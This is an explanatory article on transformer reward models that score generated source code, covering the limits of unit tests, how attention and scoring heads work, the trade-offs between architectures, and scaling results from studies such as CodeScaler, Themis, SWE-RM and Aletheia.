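# Transformer reward models for scoring generated source code

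## What a code reward model does

A code reward model is a neural network that takes a programming task and a candidate program and returns a score for the program, usually without running it. Developers use the score to pick one program out of several, or to train the model that writes the programs. The network is a transformer, the design also used in chatbots and coding assistants. Developers usually build it by further training an existing language model on programs of known quality.

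Suppose the task reads: "Write a function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n." Here are two candidate programs.

```python
# Candidate A
def sum_to(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

# Candidate B
def sum_to(n):
    return sum(range(1, n))
```

In Python, `range` stops just before its second argument, so candidate B never adds n itself, a mistake called an off-by-one error. For n = 3, candidate A returns 6 and candidate B returns 3. The scorer typically receives the task and one candidate at a time, both as plain text, and returns a number for each candidate. A's number should be higher. This is harder than it sounds, because the two programs differ by four characters and both are tidy, valid Python. Telling them apart by reading requires knowing what `range` does and following the count to its last step.

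### The terms

A *language model* handles text as *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words, or symbols such as brackets. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then draws one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process to produce an essay or a program. The draw involves chance, so the same model can write candidate A on one attempt and candidate B on the next.

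In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model's probabilities so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. The model that makes the attempts is called the *policy*. For code, the policy is the language model that writes the programs.

For code, the reward usually comes from a *unit test*, a short piece of code that calls the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, candidate A passes the unit test `sum_to(3) == 6`, and candidate B fails it. *Execution feedback* is any signal that comes from running a program, usually against unit tests. When the training reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

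A *reward model* is a trained network that scores a model's output. Chatbot developers adopted reward models because nobody could write a formula for a helpful answer. They trained a network on people's choices between answers and used its score instead. Code reward models apply the same idea to programs.

Code reward models have two uses. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n programs for one task, and the program that the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes programs for thousands of tasks, and each program's score serves as its reward.

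### Why score a program without running it

A program, unlike a helpful answer, can be checked by running it. One reason to have a reward model predict the result instead is that running code requires setup and safeguards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bare unit-test reward in under thirty lines of Python. The code writes the candidate and its tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests for at most three seconds, and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. According to a comment in the code, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox (an isolated environment where a program can do no damage), resource limits, restricted network access and a security review. These precautions are needed because a program written by a language model might delete files or loop forever.

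Running tests is manageable for a contest problem, but a change to a real software project also needs the project's own libraries, in the right versions, before any test can start. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) identifies repeating this setup for every task as a main drawback of checking code by running it. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a study of code reward models across several programming languages, adds that tests assume self-contained code that runs, while most real-world code depends on other code. According to the paper, this requirement rules out most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at once.

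Good tests are also scarce. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of code reward models, uses DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems, mostly from programming contests. DeepCoder includes a problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all. Much larger collections exist, such as KodCode (447,000 problems) and rStarCoder (418,000), but language models wrote their problems and tests. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same policy by RLVR separately on KodCode and DeepCoder, the KodCode version performed worse despite seeing nearly twice as much data.

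Generated tests can fail to catch inefficient solutions. In one rStarCoder problem, the task is to count the ways to arrange a flowerbed for any n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A brute-force recursive program passes them all, then runs out of time on larger inputs that the task allows. rStarCoder accepts an expected output when a majority of 16 model-written solutions agree on it, and Zhu and colleagues think the larger inputs probably produced no such agreement and were dropped. If so, the procedure removes the cases that separate a good solution from a poor one.

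Tests from real projects can also reject good code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests attached to bug fixes on GitHub are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the bug. Industry benchmarks for coding systems have had similar problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned a set of 500 tasks from real projects because of growing contamination (models seeing the problems in training) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks come from real software projects, and the broken ones are too strict, too vague or misleading. Not all of these faults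 are in the tests themselves, but any of them can make a test result wrong.

Reading code can also be quicker than testing it. Zhu and colleagues timed both methods on 467 contest problems with eight candidate programs each. A language model took 979 seconds to write eight tests per problem, and running every candidate on every test took another 517 seconds. CodeScaler scored the candidates in 146 seconds, about ten times as fast. If a test suite of the same size had already existed, CodeScaler would have been only about three and a half times as fast on these figures.

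A last reason is that tests miss some important qualities of code. A program that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed will pass every test that uses ordinary names, but it leaves the database open to anyone who types a command instead. Tests also don't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code. Paul and colleagues score programs on five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability together with maintainability, and security. Unit tests as people normally write them cover the first. Speed can be measured by running the program, but the measurements are noisy outside a tightly controlled environment. Even on correctness, a test suite gives the same mark to any two programs that pass everything. A reward model can rank them, though its ranking may be unreliable.

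### What running a program adds

The argument against using a reward model to score code is that running a program establishes what it does on a given input, while a human or machine reading the code has to infer it.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the reward model CodeScaler gave an incorrect program 7.53 and a correct one 3.97. The task gives a row of black and white balls as a string of 1s and 0s and asks for the fewest swaps of neighbours that move all the black balls to the right. The correct program sweeps from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. The incorrect program sweeps from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. It is more than twice as long as the correct program and has a comment on almost every step. Running both programs on the string 100 reveals the error, because the correct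 program returns 2 and the incorrect one returns 0.

CodeScaler selected this example to illustrate a bias towards longer programs, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the mistake is notable because a single three-character input was enough to expose it.

People also often misjudge whether code is correct until they run it, according to studies cited in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a website where visitors try two programs written for the same request and vote between them. Fifteen language models had to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with the output or screenshots added. Thirteen did better with the output. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 54.6% to 63.8% agreement. The other two got worse, one by more than ten points, so execution results help only a judge that can make sense of them.

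There is similar evidence from coding agents, which are language models that work on a software project in steps, opening files and running commands before they submit a change, or *patch*. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the full record of an agent's work, including its running commentary, and found that the scorer relied on that commentary. On one failed attempt, the network attended most to passages where the agent said its fix worked. However, removing only the commentary lowered the share of problems solved by the scorer's choices from 42.8% to 41.4%, while keeping only the patch lowered it to 37.6%. Most of the useful extra information was therefore elsewhere in the record, which also includes the output of the commands the agent ran, so a scorer that runs no code itself may still rely on the results of code the agent ran.

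When tests are scarce, language models can write them for execution-based rewards. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used tests from a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reward a policy with 14 billion, and the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth labels. Model-written tests look less dependable on real software projects. Jain and colleagues found that on most problems, fewer than a fifth of such tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. On a small share of problems, up to a tenth of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

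The practical objections to running code are serious, but they concern the resources that tests require and the quality of those tests. They give no reason to think that reading a program is a better way to find out whether it works. It makes sense to run code when sound tests and a sandbox are available. Developers can also combine tests with a scorer. Jain and colleagues solved 43.7% of problems when they selected patches by running tests, about the same as with the scorer, and 51% when they combined the two, which suggests that the methods fail on different problems.

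### Three things a score may stand for

A score of 0.9 for candidate A could mean that A will probably pass its tests, that A is probably correct, or that a person would probably like it. One of these can easily be true without the others. If the only test for the summing task were `sum_to(0) == 0`, candidate B would pass because it returns 0 there, so a perfect predictor of test results would give it the top score even though it is incorrect. A third program that returns `n * (n + 1) // 2` is as correct as candidate A, but some people would prefer it because it is faster, while others would prefer A because it follows the wording of the task.

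The meaning of a score depends on the labels used in training. Zhu and colleagues label a program good if it passes every test for its problem and bad otherwise. Shum and colleagues label an agent's attempt by tests that failed before the bug fix and should pass after it. Their model's score runs from 0 to 1, and they treat such scores as a stand-in for the likelihood that the attempt is correct, though strictly the model has learned the likelihood that it passes those tests. *RM -RF* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of unit tests, describes its goal more literally, as estimating the signals that execution would give without running the code. Some scores are not probabilities. CodeScaler's 7.53, for example, is on an open-ended scale and is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other programs for the same task.

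Most users want actual correctness, but it is the hardest of the three to observe, because even the summing function accepts endlessly many inputs and a test suite samples only a few. To study the gap between passing tests and being correct, Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each of 100 software tasks, then examined the patches that passed the official tests but did badly on the checklist. GPT-5 judged 54% of the checklist's complaints to be substantive, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were of little use, for instance because the checklist demanded one particular fix. Since a language model made these judgments, the 54% is a rough indication at best, though it fits the flowerbed problem in suggesting that code can pass its tests without being correct.

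Preference labels have to come from people, and there are fewer of them. Zhuo and colleagues kept about 4,700 votes from their website, many of them on web pages and games, where appearance and ease of use matter as well as correct behaviour.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first meaning. Paul and colleagues observe that work on reward models for code has largely centred on execution feedback, and that the code sections of the usual reward-model benchmarks consist entirely of pairs of working and buggy Python solutions to elementary, dated contest problems. In published work, an "accurate" code reward model is therefore usually one whose scores agree with a set of unit tests.

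## How a transformer turns a program into a score

### From text to vectors

The scorer's input is a single sequence of tokens containing the task and then the candidate program, usually with fixed wording or marker tokens in between. Zhu and colleagues write the score as r(q, c), a function of the problem q and the code c, because the same program can be right for one task and wrong for another. During reinforcement learning, they keep only one block of code from the policy's answer, so any explanation around the code can't affect the score. Shum and colleagues instead give their reward model, SWE-RM, every turn of an agent's work, including the replies from its tools, followed by the final patch and a question about whether the agent resolved the request.

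The network then replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) from a learned table. At this stage, the `n` in `def sum_to(n)` and the `n` in `range(1, n + 1)` have the same vector. The embeddings also don't encode the order of the tokens, so `a - b` and `b - a` give the same collection of vectors. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic remedy of adding a second vector that encodes each token's position. Many newer models build the position into the attention calculation instead.

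A stack of layers revises these vectors. In each layer, *attention* moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds these results to the vectors it received, so information accumulates across layers. After the last layer, the vector for the second `n` can reflect the function's header and the words "from 1 to n" in the task.

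### One attention step by hand

Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, starts from a table H with one row per token. The layer multiplies H by three learned matrices to produce three new tables, Q, K and V, which also have one row per token. A row of Q is the token's *query* and represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position. A row of K is its *key* and represents the kind of information the token can supply. A row of V is its *value*, the information itself. The output is:

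```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V
```

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. A large dot product means that the key matches the query well. d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row.

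Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of the queries and keys have a variance of about 1, their dot products have a variance of about d, so longer vectors produce more extreme scores. Without the division, one token could receive nearly all the weight early in training, which makes the weights harder to adjust.

Suppose the calculation happens at the last token of candidate A and only three earlier tokens matter. The scores and values below are invented, and each value is a single number instead of a vector.

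| Token | Scaled score | e to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| `n` | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.245 |
| `range` | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

The third column adds up to 11.107, and dividing each entry by this total gives the weights. The output is the sum of the last column, 0.42. A real layer does this for every position and runs many such calculations in parallel, each with different learned matrices. Each parallel calculation is an *attention head*.

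### The scalar head

After the last layer, the scorer keeps one vector, h, which belongs to the last token of the input. A *scalar head*, which has nothing to do with the attention heads, turns this vector into the score:

```
r = w·h + b
```

Here r is the score, w is a learned vector of the same length as h, the dot stands for the dot product, and b is a learned number. *VERIRL* (Teng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to score programs in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. It starts from a language model for code, feeds the last token's final vector into a linear head, and trains the head together with the rest of the network.

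The number b does not affect whether program A or program B scores higher, because it cancels out of the difference between their scores, w·(h_A − h_B). Training that only compares programs therefore does not determine the zero point of the scale, so CodeScaler's score of 7.53 has no meaning by itself.

We can trace how a change to one operator affects the score by treating the attention step above as the whole network, so that h is 0.42. If w is 3 and b is 0.5, the score is 3 × 0.42 + 0.5 = 1.76. Replacing `+` with `-` makes the program sum `range(1, n - 1)` and return 1 instead of 6 for n = 3. The new token has its own embedding, so it has its own key and value. Suppose the key still produces an attention score of 2, but the value is −1 instead of 1. The attention output becomes −0.665 − 0.245 = −0.91, and the program's score becomes 3 × (−0.91) + 0.5 = −2.23.

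In a real network, the attention weights would usually change too, and the remaining layers would spread the difference to later positions. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that the incorrect program scores lower. If training had left `+` and `-` with nearly the same keys and values, the two programs would have received nearly the same score.

SWE-RM and the scorer that Jain and colleagues built for R2E-Gym compute the score from next-token probabilities, without a separate scalar head. The score is the probability that the next token after the input is YES, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

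This method works much like a scalar head. A language model typically computes its token probabilities by taking the dot product of h with a learned vector for each token and applying softmax. All the other tokens cancel out of the YES/NO ratio, so the score is the dot product of h with the difference between the YES and NO vectors, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. That difference plays the role of w.

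### Why the score comes from the last token

Language models that write text from left to right are usually *decoders*. They learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so training has to stop them from using later tokens. The *causal mask* does this by adding a table M to the scaled scores:

```
softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V
```

Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so M contains 0 wherever a position may use a token and minus infinity wherever it may not. This approach comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, a blocked token gets no weight. If the worked step took place at `n`, which comes before `+`, with the same scores, the mask would block `+`. The weights on `n` and `range` would rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be −0.73 instead of 0.42.

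A decoder's score comes from the last token because the mask makes it the only position that can always use the whole task and the whole program. Candidates A and B, for example, are identical up to the `n` inside `range`, so a decoder computes the same vectors for both at every position up to that point, in every layer. A score taken from any of those positions would be the same for the correct program and the incorrect one.

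The order of the input matters for the same reason. Because the task comes first, every token of the program can use it, but the vectors for the task can't reflect the program. Similarly, if a program calls a helper function defined further down the file, the vector at the call can't include anything from the definition, so only later positions can combine the two.

An *encoder* leaves out the causal mask, so its attention is *bidirectional*. In *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), an encoder computes the output at any position from the entire sequence, while a decoder uses only the positions up to that one. Changing `+` to `-` can therefore alter every vector in an encoder, including the first. The vector for the call to the helper function can also draw directly on the definition below it. Because every position has access to the whole program, the score can come from any of them, and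 designers often use a special marker token at the front of the input.

### Why attention is not execution

Attention suits code because the meaning of a name often depends on another line. In candidate A, the `n` inside `range` refers to the parameter `n` in the function's header. If the query from the later `n` matches the key from the earlier one, attention moves information about the parameter to the place where the program uses it. This takes one attention step even if the definition is 500 lines away, as long as both lines fit in the input.

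Wan and colleagues found evidence that networks trained on code learn links of a related kind. They examined two encoders, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and parsed programs into syntax trees, in which the parts of a statement or expression share a branch. Among pairs of tokens that had a high attention weight and were non-adjacent in the text, they counted how many had the same parent in the tree. They conclude that attention aligns strongly with syntax. For example, in the condition `if exit_code is not None`, one attention head closely connected `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None`.

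But a variable's definition and its use are often in different statements, in separate branches of the tree. To help connect them, GraphCodeBERT includes the flow of data between variables in its training.

A transformer scorer doesn't run the program, even if it links a definition to its use perfectly. To run `sum_to(1000)`, Python adds a thousand numbers and updates a total each time. The scorer has a fixed number of layers, however many times the loop would run. It also usually has no value for `n`, because its score should cover every input the task allows. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a transformer with a causal mask as a learned algorithm that operates on its input. For a scorer, that input includes the candidate program, which the network processes as data rather than executes. The network may learn to imitate short calculations, but its design doesn't guarantee that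 it imitates them correctly.

Python can't run a program with a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, but a scorer returns a number for it as for any other text. Zhu and colleagues warn that this number can be unpredictably high if the program looks plausible. During reinforcement learning, they parse each program before scoring it, which doesn't require running it, and replace any that fails to parse with an empty string.

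*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) tested something close to this gap in models that detect security vulnerabilities. It measured the overlap between the tokens with the highest attention weights and the tokens involved in a bug, as a share of all the tokens in either group. The median overlap was between 10% and 20% for every model and dataset, although a few attention heads reached 40% or 50%. The models attended to statements that might be vulnerable, but much less to the path by which execution reaches the bug. That path often determines whether the code is vulnerable. For example, copying text into a fixed block of memory is dangerous unless an earlier line has checked the text's length.

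### Inputs that are too long to score

This works only if the input fits in the model's *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can accept at once. A contest solution fits easily, but a coding agent's *trajectory* (the full record of its steps on one task) often doesn't, because it includes the files the agent opened and the output of its commands.

Shum and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI later abandoned. An agent made 32 attempts at each task, and the reward model picked one. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt passed the tests. Any attempt whose trajectory was longer than the context window received no score, so the reward model couldn't choose it even if it was correct.

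| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories scored | Resolve rate after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32k | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64k | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128k | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256k | 100% | 74.4% |

The policy was probably Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of these tasks without any selection. If so, selection with a 16k window gave no improvement, which is expected because 199 out of 200 trajectories had no score. Several earlier scorers for coding agents, including the one from Jain and colleagues, had a 32k window, which would have covered only an eighth of these trajectories. The trajectories that don't fit also matter more than average, since difficult tasks tend to produce the longest ones.

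Most of the improvement came between 32k and 128k, where the share of scored trajectories rose from 12.5% to nearly all. The final step to 256k allowed only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories to be scored, yet the resolve rate rose by another 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Those extra trajectories could explain the gain, but it could also be due to chance.

According to Shum and colleagues, a 256k model needs only about twice the GPU memory of a 32k model. They also expect roughly the same delay, because the model produces only one token and can process the input in parallel. The attention formula gives some reason to doubt that the delay would stay the same, since QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens. An input eight times as long therefore has 64 times as many entries. Parallel hardware can do some of this extra work without adding delay, but probably not all of it.

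### What attention weights reveal about a score

Attention weights seem to offer a convenient explanation of a score, because the network already computes them, they sum to 1, and software can colour them onto the program. After a scorer judged a failed fix to be correct, Jain and colleagues used attention weights to find the passages mentioned earlier, in which the agent claimed success. They slid a window along the agent's trajectory and averaged the attention from the final YES or NO position to the tokens in each window.

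High attention weights on these claims don't show that the claims caused the high score. A weight measures only how much of a value enters the average, and the value may be close to zero. If the value of `+` in the worked step were 0 instead of 1, `+` would still have two-thirds of the weight but would add nothing to the sum. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that in CodeBERT, a measure that also accounts for the size of the transformed vectors captured the syntax of Java and Python programs better than attention weights alone.

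Depth also makes attention weights harder to interpret. After several layers, the vector at a closing bracket may contain information from the whole line before it, so a high weight on that bracket in the last layer could reflect almost anything on the line. The weights differ between layers and heads, so the conclusion depends on which ones the researcher averages or selects. Both problems also apply to the findings on syntax and vulnerabilities.

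*Follow-up Attention* (2022) compared language models' attention weights with where programmers look while reading code. The highest correlation was a weak 0.23, for CodeGen. Even a strong correlation would only have shown that the model and the programmers focus on the same places. *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) reports that CodeBERT gives more attention to certain syntax tokens and statements when its predictions are correct. This could mean that attention to them helps, or that programs containing many of them are easier to judge. Neither study examined a reward model, so they are at best indirect evidence about code scorers.

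A more direct approach is to remove part of the input and see what changes. For the comparison described earlier, Jain and colleagues trained one scorer without the agent's commentary and another on the patch alone. Removing the commentary had only a modest effect on selection. The full scorer was right about 71.8% of attempts, the version without commentary about 68.8%, and the patch-only version about 68.0%. The commentary therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the trajectory's benefit for accuracy but about a quarter of its benefit for selection, so how much it matters depends on what the scorer is used for.

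These experiments also don't show what the original scorer relied on, because each version was a newly trained network. A scorer trained without the commentary may learn to make better use of the command output. The drop in performance therefore measures how much the commentary adds that the rest of the input can't replace, and the original scorer may have relied on the commentary more than the drop suggests.

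Testing whether the wording of the commentary affects a trained scorer's output requires changing the scorer's input. Deleting the commentary is risky because the network was never trained on records without it, so its absence may affect the score. A cleaner test would change "the fix works" to "the fix may not work" and leave the patch and the command output alone, so that any drop in the score would be due to the wording alone.

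## Choosing an architecture

Attention works in much the same way in every transformer scorer, but developers have to choose what the network processes at once and what it outputs. Those choices largely determine how much computation a score takes. In this table, n is the number of candidate programs for one task, and a *pass* is one run of an input through the network.

| Design | Input | Output | Work for n candidates |
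|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifier | Task and one program | A probability for each outcome, such as "correct" or "type error" | n passes, usually through a small network |
| Encoder-decoder critic | Task in the encoder, one program in the decoder | Outcome probabilities for the program or for each token | n passes |
| Decoder with a scalar head | Task and one program | One number on an open-ended scale | n passes |
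| Decoder with yes/no scoring | Task, one program or trajectory, and a question | One number from 0 to 1 | n passes |
| Judge that reasons about one program | Task and one program | Written reasoning, then a written score | n passes, each followed by up to thousands of generated tokens |
| Judge that compares programs | Task and two or more programs | Usually written reasoning, then the label of the best program | One answer for a short list, or n(n − 1)/2 answers to compare every pair |

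Generating tokens takes much longer than processing input tokens, because the network can process a whole input in parallel but has to finish each generated token before starting the next.

### Early classifiers that predicted errors

*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala et al., 2022) introduced CodeRanker, an encoder classifier that predicts what would happen if a program ran. Its labels can be just "correct" and "incorrect", but Inala and colleagues also trained it to predict the exact error that Python would report. Suppose a third candidate for the summing task contained `range(1, n + "1")`. Python would stop with a TypeError, because it can't add text to a number. A label that names this error gives the network more information about the fault than "incorrect" would. CodeRanker ranks programs by the probability it gives to the "correct" label.

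CodeRanker started from CodeBERT, one of the encoders in the attention studies described earlier. CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters, so scoring a program takes little compute. However, it accepts at most 512 tokens, and a long contest problem can use most of them, leaving few for the program.

*CodeRL* (Le et al., 2022) uses an encoder-decoder network as a *critic*, which estimates how well the policy's program will turn out. The encoder reads the problem, and the decoder reads the program from left to right with access to the encoder's vectors. The critic pools the vectors of all the program's tokens into one and uses it to predict one of four outcomes: the program doesn't compile, crashes, fails a test, or passes every test.

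CodeRL then applied the same prediction to each token. Unit tests give one result for a whole program, so they don't show which tokens were responsible. CodeRL used the critic's token-level probabilities for the observed outcome as weights to spread the result across the program. During training, the tests still determined whether a program had succeeded, a role that later code reward models took over.

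Paul and colleagues explain part of the shift away from these early designs. Models that imitated test results could be poorly calibrated without a reference solution, so later work trained scorers on preference pairs, which hold up better when labels are noisy. Scorers also moved to decoder networks, because most large pretrained language models are decoders and developers who want a scorer with billions of parameters usually start from one.

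Paul and colleagues compare reward models from decoder families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Their results don't show that the causal mask is an advantage, because the comparison has no encoder of the same size and training.

The literature isn't always clear about which design a model uses. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) describes existing code verifiers as mostly encoder-only and cites CodeScaler as an example. That label is very probably wrong for CodeScaler, which comes in sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all also found in the Qwen3 family of decoders. CodeScaler's results are best read as evidence about decoders with a scalar output.

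### Decoders that return a number

A decoder with a scalar head scores each program in one pass without generating text. Its output can take any value, so two different programs almost never receive the same score. Themis-RM, a family of scorers from Paul and colleagues, also accepts an instruction that names a quality such as security or speed. It can therefore score the same program differently for each quality, though each score requires its own pass.

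Yes/no scoring, the method that SWE-RM uses, has nearly the same cost. Shum and colleagues compute the score from l_yes and l_no, the log-probabilities of the two words:

```
r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))
```

Suppose l_yes is −0.2 and l_no is −1.8. Raising e to these powers gives probabilities of 0.819 and 0.165, so the score is 0.819 / 0.984, or about 0.83.

The score depends only on the difference between l_yes and l_no, so values of −2.2 and −3.8 would also give 0.83, even though the network would then put 87% of its probability on tokens other than YES and NO. A developer who looked only at the score would miss this sign that the network had mishandled the input. Training makes such outputs less likely, because it teaches SWE-RM to produce YES or NO at exactly this position.

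Yes/no scoring lets developers keep the language model's existing output layer and train the model with ordinary next-token prediction. It also produces a number between 0 and 1, which is convenient for setting a threshold. The formula guarantees that range, but the training determines whether the score is an accurate probability, meaning that 83% of the trajectories that score 0.83 succeed.

SWE-RM also saves computation inside the network by using a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as a model with 3 billion parameters. The hardware still has to hold all 30 billion in memory.

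### Judges that write and judges that compare

A *generative judge* outputs its verdict as tokens, often after written reasoning. Given candidate B, it might write that `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so when n is 3 the program adds only 1 and 2 and gets 3 instead of 6.

A generative judge gets around the fixed number of layers that limits a scalar scorer by feeding each token it writes back into the network. It can therefore follow a loop one step at a time and use more computation on harder programs, though it can still make a mistake at any step. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite studies that found no causal link between a model's written reasoning and its final answer, so a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that the verdict came from it.

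A judge can score one program at a time or pick the best of several. Comparison makes some errors easier to find. If two candidates differ only by a missing `+ 1`, showing them together isolates the error, and the judge doesn't have to assign it a point value.

A drawback of pairwise models is that the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates need 16 passes through a scalar model but form 120 pairs. Paul and colleagues note that pairwise models can also produce *intransitive* preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scalar scores can't do this, because numbers always have an order. A judge that reads the whole list at once avoids the separate comparisons, but its input grows with each program.

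Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared four ways of training a judge with 7 billion parameters. The judge was trained on either pairs or lists of up to five programs, and it either chose the best program or scored each one from 0 to 10. When tested on pairs, the judge trained to choose from lists was right 80.0% of the time. The other three were right 77.2% to 78.2% of the time, with margins of error of about one point.

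On a separate set of correct and buggy programs, choosing from lists again did best, at 73.2%, and scoring pairs did worst, at 67.4%. Lists may help because a random guess is less likely to earn a reward when there are more options. But the differences are modest, and a judge that writes scores can evidently still distinguish many good programs from bad ones when given them together.

### How much size helps

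Themis-RM and CodeScaler both come in several sizes. The accuracy figures below come from Themis's benchmark of about 8,900 preference pairs, which cover five qualities of code. The last column gives an 8-billion-parameter policy's average result on four coding benchmarks after training on CodeScaler's scores.

| Parameters | Themis-RM, all qualities | Themis-RM, correctness only | CodeScaler, all qualities | Policy trained with CodeScaler |
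|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 79.26% | 77.00% | | |
| 1.7 billion | 83.04% | 82.82% | 73.75% | 35.40 |
| 4 billion | 88.39% | 89.72% | 77.97% | 37.20 |
| 8 billion | 89.78% | 91.75% | 79.12% | 38.56 |
| 14 billion | 91.19% | 92.74% | | |
| 32 billion | 91.82% | 94.27% | | |

Themis-RM's overall score rises 12.6 points from its smallest version to its largest, and it has gained 9.1 of those points by 4 billion parameters. Going from 14 to 32 billion adds only 0.6 points, about the margin of error for a benchmark of this size. The correctness score still rises by 1.5 points in that step, so a large model may be worth the extra computation for a developer who cares mainly about whether programs work.

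The last column is closer to what developers want, because it measures the programs the policy writes after training. The policy scored 24.96 before reinforcement learning and 37.01 after Zhu and colleagues trained it with unit tests. Training with the smallest CodeScaler produced most of that improvement, the middle one roughly matched the unit tests, and the largest beat them by 1.55 points. Each increase in size helped, though gains of one or two points could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

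Size doesn't make up for unsuitable training. Paul and colleagues report that correctness scores improve with size within every family they tested, but in their own results AceCodeRM, an earlier code reward model, scores 82.48% on correctness with 7 billion parameters and only 73.67% with 32 billion. The smallest Themis-RM has a higher overall average than several general-purpose models with more than 70 billion parameters, though it had the advantage of training on the five qualities that the benchmark tests.

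The results for coding agents are similar. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with an older scorer built on a 32-billion-parameter model. When each picked from 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM's choices solved 74.6% of tasks. The older scorer's choices solved 65.4%, slightly less than the agent's 67.0% without selection. SWE-RM uses about a tenth as many parameters per token, but it also had newer training data and a much longer context window, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its mixture-of-experts design.

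### What a reasoning judge needs from its training

Reasoning judges take a lot of compute to train and run, and *Aletheia* mainly studies which parts of that compute are necessary. Its judges receive a contest problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test. The prompt includes this fact, and the judge has to name the passing program.

The judge learns by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. It receives a reward of 1 for naming the correct program and 0 for naming another, and it loses a point for breaking the required format. The full recipe uses GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question (16 in this study), then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

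Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed long reasoning, negative samples and on-policy training one at a time. To test long reasoning, they replaced a model that habitually reasons at length (up to 16,384 tokens) with one that writes a short analysis (up to 4,096). To test negative samples, they trained a judge only on its correct answers, so it never learned directly from its mistakes. To test on-policy training, in which the judge learns from answers its current version has just produced, they used DPO instead, which here learns from a fixed collection of right and wrong answers.

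The table shows how often each judge named the correct program, averaged over four test sets, three of them intentionally different from the training data. Guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time. The dollar figures are the estimated cost of one training step.

| Training recipe | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% ($7.81) | 65.1% ($15.10) | 80.5% ($36.99) |
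| Short reasoning | 35.4% ($0.59) | 50.1% ($2.07) | 54.3% ($9.46) |
| No negative samples | 32.3% ($4.17) | 52.7% ($6.95) | 67.2% ($12.91) |
| No on-policy training | 21.1% ($5.95) | 55.9% ($6.40) | 73.9% ($7.09) |

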